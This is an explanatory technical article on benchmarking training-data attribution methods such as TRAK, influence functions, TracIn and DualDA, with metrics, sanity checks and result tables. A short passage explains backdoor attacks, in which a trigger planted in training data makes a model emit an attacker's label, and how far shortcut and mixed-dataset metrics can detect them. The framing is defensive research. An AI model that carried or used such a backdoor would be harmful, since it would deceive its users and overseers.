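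Shortcut detection uses data with a planted feature, such as a white box on some images of the digit 0 in the MNIST benchmark. The test inputs also contain the feature, and users can filter out those where the model probably did not rely on it. For each remaining input, the metric uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how high the altered training images rank compared with clean ones. Precision is the share of altered images among the examples checked so far, and recall is the share of all altered images found so far.

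Bareeva and colleagues chose the AUPRC because altered images are rare. Suppose 100 of 60,000 training images have the box, and a method ranks them 901st to 1,000th. The area under the ROC curve is 0.985, even though a person checking the list from the top would see 900 clean images before the first one with a box. The AUPRC is only about 0.05. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the share of altered images, here 0.002, so even a low AUPRC can be far above chance.

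A method can score low without being wrong. If hundreds of training images have the box, removing one probably changes the model very little, so a method designed to predict the effect of removal may correctly give each image a small attribution score. The box also makes these images easy to learn. Representer points and TRAK give little weight to examples that the model classifies with confidence, so they may rank boxed images low even when the model depends on them.

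The mixed datasets metric adds whole images to the training data, instead of a feature. The model trains on a large base dataset and a small, very different one, such as CIFAR-10 and handwritten zeros from MNIST. All the added images get the same label from the base dataset. For test images from the small dataset that the model assigns to that label, the AUPRC measures how high the attribution method ranks the added training images. Quanda takes the idea from Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2022 work on training-set attacks, in which an attacker inserts harmful examples into the training data. Quanda classifies the metric as a heuristic, although in practice it resembles shortcut detection.

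These two metrics are the closest Quanda has to a test for backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training examples so that the model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Quanda's developers mention backdoor detection as a possible downstream task, but the library has no metric of that name. In the MNIST shortcut benchmark, the images with the box are correctly labeled as zeros, whereas many attackers also change the labels. The mixed datasets test uses false labels, but its added images have little in common with the rest of the data, which should make them easier to find.

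Both tests also start from test inputs that are known to contain the planted feature or to come from the added dataset. A defender facing an unknown attack has no such inputs. A good score therefore shows that a method can trace a known trigger to its source, which is useful once a suspicious input has turned up, but not that it can discover the attack.

### Sanity checks that random scores pass

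Model randomization tests whether attribution scores depend on the model. Quanda randomizes the model's parameters and creates a second explainer for the randomized model. For each test input, it computes the Spearman correlation between the original and new scores, then averages these correlations over the test set. If the scores hardly change, they cannot reflect much of what the model learned. For example, a method that compares raw pixels ignores the model, so its correlation would be exactly 1.

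The 2026 documentation lists correlations closer to 0 as better. This corrects the 2024 paper, which treats lower correlations as better and so would make −1 the ideal result. A method whose scores merely changed sign after randomization would get −1, yet it would still produce the same ranking in reverse. The test takes roughly twice as much computation as explaining the test inputs once, because it needs a second full set of attributions.

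Top-k cardinality tests whether the scores depend on the test input. It collects the $k$ highest-ranked training examples for each of $m$ test inputs and counts how many different examples there are:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{j=1}^{m} \text{top}_k(z'_j)\right|}{m \cdot k}.$$

If three test images have the top-2 lists {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}, the lists contain three different examples out of a possible six, so the score is 0.5. A method that always returned the same few outliers would get $1/m$. The maximum score falls below 1 when $m \cdot k$ exceeds the size of the training set. With 10,000 test images, $k = 10$ and 60,000 training images, the maximum is 0.6.

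An explainer that draws random numbers passes both the model randomization and top-$k$ cardinality tests. On a training set of 60,000 images, two independent sets of random scores have a correlation within about 0.01 of zero, which is nearly perfect for model randomization. For 100 test images and $k = 5$, random top-5 lists rarely overlap, and the expected cardinality score is 0.996. So these heuristics can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't show that a method works.

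These metrics can also give a good method a low score. If a model classifies 100 test images by a white box that appears in only 20 training images, an accurate method should return those 20 images repeatedly, and its cardinality score would be low. Model randomization has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues computed attributions from randomly initialized models: logistic regression and a small three-layer network on MNIST, and ResNet-9 on images of cats and dogs. TRAK's scores still had an LDS clearly above zero and found wrong labels better than chance, and they improved when averaged over more untrained models. Influence functions and TracIn also beat chance, though by less, while representer points were close to random.

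Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients are informative before training because they already point in directions that reduce the loss. Two examples with similar gradients in an untrained network may well affect each other later. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the correlation between scores from trained and untrained models, but their results make it plausible that a sound method would keep some of its ranking after randomization, which the metric would penalize. A small positive correlation may therefore not be a problem, though one near 1 is still a serious warning.

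### Fact tracing in language models

For the three fact-tracing metrics, each query is a fact, and the attribution method ranks the training texts. Quanda's ready-made benchmarks use facts from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to passages stating them.

Mean reciprocal rank and recall at $k$ both measure how high a text that states the fact appears in this ranking. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first such text. If the positions for three facts are 1, 4 and 10, the mean is $(1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45$. Quanda's documentation defines recall at $k$ as the share of facts with at least one such text in the top $k$, which is 0.67 in this example when $k = 5$. In information retrieval, "recall" usually means the share of all relevant texts that are found, which can be much lower.

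Neither metric tests whether the text influenced the model. A keyword search could find a sentence that states a fact without using the model, which may have learned the fact from other passages that only imply it. Tail patch comes closer to a causal test. It trains the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked texts and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared tail patch with the LDS on a small GPT-2 model. The LDS required training 500 models, five on each of 100 subsets, whereas tail patch needs one training step per query. The two measures rose together almost in a straight line across methods and settings. The main exception was the method based on similarity of hidden representations. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it doesn't use gradients and so doesn't select for examples that would change the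 model most in a training step.

Li and colleagues conclude that tail patch can replace the LDS for models too large to retrain, and they used it for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. But they compared it with the LDS only on the small model. The two metrics also use different parts of the ranking, since the LDS adds up scores over whole subsets while tail patch uses only the top few examples. Tail patch results also depend on the settings of the extra training step. For the larger models, they chose the learning rate and batch size by hand because the original training settings were impractical.

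On the 7-billion-parameter model, the plain dot product of gradients scored 0.41% on tail patch, against 0.55% for LoGRA, an influence-function method that works with compressed gradients. The dot product predicts the effect of a small training step, so one might have expected it to score higher. Perhaps the extra training step in tail patch is too large for that prediction to hold.

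## How the attribution methods compare

The 2024 Quanda paper includes one experiment, which mainly shows what the library can do. Later studies tested more methods on more datasets. How the methods rank in those studies depends heavily on the choice of test and on each method's settings.

### The Tiny ImageNet experiment

Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. Bareeva and colleagues made two altered copies of it. In one copy, they merged the cat breeds into a single class and the dog breeds into another. They also put a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images and added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball". In the other copy, they gave 30% of the images wrong labels.

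They then took ResNet-18, a standard image classifier pretrained on the much larger ImageNet, and trained it further on each copy for 10 epochs (passes through the data). The model trained on the merged classes, boxes and sketches reached 56% accuracy, and the one trained on wrong labels reached 43%.

The experiment covered representer points, Arnoldi influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and a random explainer. Bareeva and colleagues scored them on subclass detection, shortcut detection, mixed datasets, top-k cardinality and mislabelled-data detection. They left out the LDS, so the experiment doesn't test whether any method predicts the results of retraining.

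The paper shows the scores only in a chart and doesn't list the values or rank the methods in the text. Readers need to know the chance levels to interpret the chart, because they differ greatly between metrics. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the yellow box appears on 100 of 100,000 images, and random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.001 on shortcut detection. They would get about 0.002 on the panda sketches, if all 200 were in the training set. A bar at 0.05 would look like a failure even though it is 25 to 50 times the chance level. Random scores get about 0.5 on mislabelled-data detection and usually come close to the maximum on top-k cardinality.

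Bareeva and colleagues give two caveats. They ran TRAK on only one model, although it is meant to average over several. To save computation, they also applied influence functions and TracIn only to the last layer, so these methods used less information about the model.

The last-layer restriction also makes the methods more alike. Let $e(z_i)$ be the model's error on a training example, meaning its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). With the usual classification loss, the last layer's gradient is the hidden features $h(z_i)$ multiplied by this error. Ignoring the bias terms, the dot product of two such gradients is

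$$\big(e(z)^\top e(z_i)\big)\,\big(h(z)^\top h(z_i)\big).$$

Like representer points, last-layer TracIn with one checkpoint multiplies hidden-layer similarity by a weight. Influence functions start from the same gradients as TracIn and also apply the inverse Hessian. So three of the four real methods used the same hidden features and differed mainly in how they weighted them.

Another problem for TracIn is that its formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Bareeva and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. The experiment compares versions of the methods that need less compute, so a low score for one of them is weak evidence of how the method performs at its best.

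### Nine methods on three datasets

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of nine methods, run with Quanda. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on Quanda. They were not neutral, because one of the methods, DualDA, is their own.

DualDA resembles representer points in that it refits the final layer and splits its output into contributions from the training examples. It does this with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to separate the classes by a margin. For a class $c$, the score is

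$$\tau_{\text{DualDA}}(z, D)_i = \lambda_{ic}\, h(z_i)^\top h(z),$$

where $\lambda_{ic}$ is the weight of training example $i$ in the SVM's decision about that class. Examples that lie safely beyond the margin have a weight of zero, so many training images get a score of exactly zero. A setting called $C$ controls how many. At $C = 0.1$ on AwA2, the collection of animal photographs, 0.1% of the training images accounted for practically all of the attribution.

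The other methods were representer points, TRAK, TracIn, gradient dot product, gradient cosine similarity, and three kinds of influence function (Arnoldi, EK-FAC and LiSSA). LiSSA is the slow iterative procedure that Koh and Liang used. Yolcu and colleagues tested all nine methods on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for AwA2, with 2,000 test images each. Their seven metrics included class detection, subclass detection, shortcut detection, mislabelled-data detection and the LDS. For class detection, they counted matches among the top five training examples.

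Averaged over the metrics, DualDA ranked fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on AwA2. It was also the fastest method on every dataset. Including preparation time, it was 175 to 520 times faster than the most efficient influence function. LiSSA took 35 minutes for one AwA2 test image, or almost seven weeks for all 2,000, while DualDA took at most 4 milliseconds per image after fitting the SVM.

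The AwA2 scores show how much the methods' results varied by task:

- **Class detection:** DualDA scored 1. Representer points, Arnoldi and TracIn did better than most of the others, which scored below 0.2.
- **Subclass detection:** No method scored above 0.8, and DualDA came second.
- **Shortcut detection:** DualDA scored 1, representer points scored 0.2 and everything else failed almost completely.
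- **Mislabelled-data detection:** Most methods did reasonably well, but representer points did not. LiSSA has no score because computing self-influence for the whole training set would have taken about a year.
- **LDS:** DualDA came third, although it was not designed to predict the results of retraining.

In the shortcut test, Yolcu and colleagues added the shortcut to images from other classes and kept only those that the model then assigned to the shortcut's class. The shortcut probably decided these predictions, yet seven methods failed the test almost completely. One likely reason is that the altered training images were easy to learn, which lowers their scores under several methods.

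DualDA's success is also relevant to the last-layer caveat in the Quanda paper. DualDA uses only features from the last hidden layer, yet it beat methods that use gradients from the whole network. In these tests, at least, that layer seems to contain enough information, and the weighting matters more.

DualDA ranked in the top three on six of nine scores on MNIST, all nine on CIFAR-10 and eight on AwA2, but these counts use the best value of $C$ for each metric, while the other methods mostly ran with fixed, recommended settings. (Two of the seven metrics produce two scores each.) On MNIST, DualDA failed at shortcut detection with all three values of $C$ in the main comparison and got a perfect score only at $C = 10^{-9}$. On AwA2, its subclass score ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 depending on $C$. With a single value chosen in advance, DualDA would probably do worse than these rankings suggest.

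### Training on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images

Two of the seven metrics retrain the model on part of the data. Yolcu and colleagues ranked the training images by their mean absolute attribution score across the test images. Coreset selection keeps only the highest-ranked images, and a good ranking should preserve the model's performance. Adversarial data pruning removes those images instead, which should make the model much worse if the ranking is good.

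The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models trained on only 10% of the images.

| Method | Trained on highest-ranked 10% | Trained on lowest-ranked 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| DualDA, $C = 10$ | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| Representer points | 45.9% | 67.9% |
| Arnoldi | 40.4% | 65.8% |
| Dot product of gradients | 39.0% | 61.3% |
| TRAK | 38.2% | 65.8% |
| EK-FAC | 35.8% | 63.3% |
| TracIn | 28.2% | 60.7% |
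| Cosine of gradients | 27.5% | 44.5% |
| DualDA, $C = 10^{-7}$ | 24.1% | 29.4% |

For every method, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 images trained a worse model than the lowest-ranked ones. Taking the absolute value of the scores may explain this, because it treats harmful and helpful examples alike. An odd or confusing image can have large scores of both signs and end up near the top. If that is the cause, the result reflects how the scores were combined more than the attribution methods themselves.

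LiSSA did best in the left-hand column, but probably not because it found good training images. Models trained on the top and bottom tenths of its ranking were almost equally accurate, as one would expect if the ranking were arbitrary. The published tables don't include a random selection, so readers can't check this directly.

Methods that do well on one test also tend to do badly on the other. Higher numbers are better in the left column and lower numbers are better in the right. Among the eight methods other than DualDA, the rank correlation between performance on the two tests is −0.88. DualDA can do well on both, but only with a different setting for each, as $C = 10$ works better for selection and $C = 10^{-7}$ for pruning.

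Some of the AwA2 pruning results may be artefacts. With $C = 10$, models trained on the lowest-ranked 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the images had accuracies of 12%, 26%, 37% and 51%. On MNIST, the same setting gave about 98% accuracy even with the lowest-ranked 10%. Perhaps most AwA2 images have a score of zero and tie for last place. AwA2 stores its images in one folder per animal, so if the software broke ties by file order, the lowest-ranked 10% would contain only a few kinds of animal. A model can't recognise animals it has never seen, so accuracy would rise roughly in line with the share of data kept. With LiSSA, accuracy rose similarly, from 9% to 20%, 32% and 40%, so its ranking may also have followed the file order.

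### Linear models and neural networks

In the benchmark that Deng and colleagues published with dattri in 2024, a different method, TRAK, performed best in most settings, while influence functions did well on linear models. The benchmark's three tests are agreement with leave-one-out retraining, the LDS and the detection of wrong labels.

Deng and colleagues tested four ways of handling the Hessian in influence functions. On logistic regression, explicit inversion and two iterative procedures, conjugate gradient and LiSSA, did much better than random on all three tests. Arnoldi did much better than random at finding wrong labels and somewhat better on the other two tests. This is unsurprising because logistic regression nearly meets the assumptions behind the formula.

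On neural networks, all four methods were close to random on leave-one-out retraining. Leave-one-out results are noisy, so this does not prove that the methods failed. On the LDS, conjugate gradient and LiSSA beat random scores, but Arnoldi and explicit inversion did not.

Explicit inversion was close to random on all three tests for neural networks, even though it is the most exact of the four methods. Exactness may be a disadvantage here because the Hessian of a neural network often has eigenvalues close to zero, and inverting these turns small errors into very large ones. An iterative procedure that stops early never fully inverts them, so it works a little like damping.

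### How much the settings matter

A difference between two methods in a benchmark may come from their settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) examines this for influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra. The experiments use a simple network on MNIST, ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. They vary one or two settings at a time around the defaults from the original papers and compute the LDS with 50 retrained models. For TRAK, the settings include the size of the random projection, the number of training epochs and a regularization constant, which stabilizes the matrix inversion as damping does.

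Tuning an attribution method by LDS requires retraining many models, which efficient methods are meant to avoid. The study therefore also proposes a way to choose settings without retraining. Its experiments may still miss interactions between settings that it didn't vary together. For example, the best regularization for TRAK may depend on the projection size.

Projection size gives an idea of how large such effects can be. In the comparison by Yolcu and colleagues, TRAK compressed each gradient to 2,048 numbers, while TracIn and the two plain gradient comparisons used 128. If two gradients are at right angles, their cosine is 0, but the estimate after projection to $k$ numbers is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.09 for 128 numbers and 0.02 for 2,048.

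An error of 0.09 matters because a method has to find the highest score among tens of thousands. If 50,000 training images were all unrelated to the test image, the highest estimated cosine among them would be around 0.37 by chance with 128 numbers per gradient, compared with 0.09 with 2,048. With 128 numbers, a training image with a true cosine of 0.3 could therefore rank below unrelated images. This could lower scores on class detection, which uses only the top of the ranking. The LDS should be affected less because it adds up scores over thousands of examples, so some of the errors cancel out.

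### Why the rankings disagree

No method was best everywhere in these studies, nor across all the tasks in DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark for language models. Some of the results also suggest that wrong labels are relatively easy to find. Most methods found them in the comparison by Yolcu and colleagues, and three of the four influence-function variants beat random scores on neural networks in dattri's benchmark.

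The results differ most clearly for TRAK, which led most of dattri's settings but was in the middle of the CIFAR-10 table above. The choice of tests could explain much of this difference. Two of dattri's three tests compare scores with retrained models, which suits TRAK because it was designed to predict the results of retraining. Yolcu and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked examples shared a class or a shortcut with the test image, and there is no particular reason to expect TRAK to do well at that.

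The number of models also matters. A presentation by IBM Research groups single-model TRAK with influence functions and TracIn at the final checkpoint, because they all approximate the effect of training the finished model a little further. A method could predict that effect accurately and still get a low LDS. Averaging TRAK over several models brings it closer to what the LDS measures.

"Influence functions" refers to last-layer Arnoldi in the Quanda experiment, but the other studies use the term for several procedures with very different results. LiSSA beat random scores on the LDS for neural networks in dattri's benchmark, yet its CIFAR-10 ranking in the later comparison by Yolcu and colleagues looks almost arbitrary. They restricted LiSSA to the last layer and ranked images by average absolute score, so the poor result may not apply to LiSSA in general.
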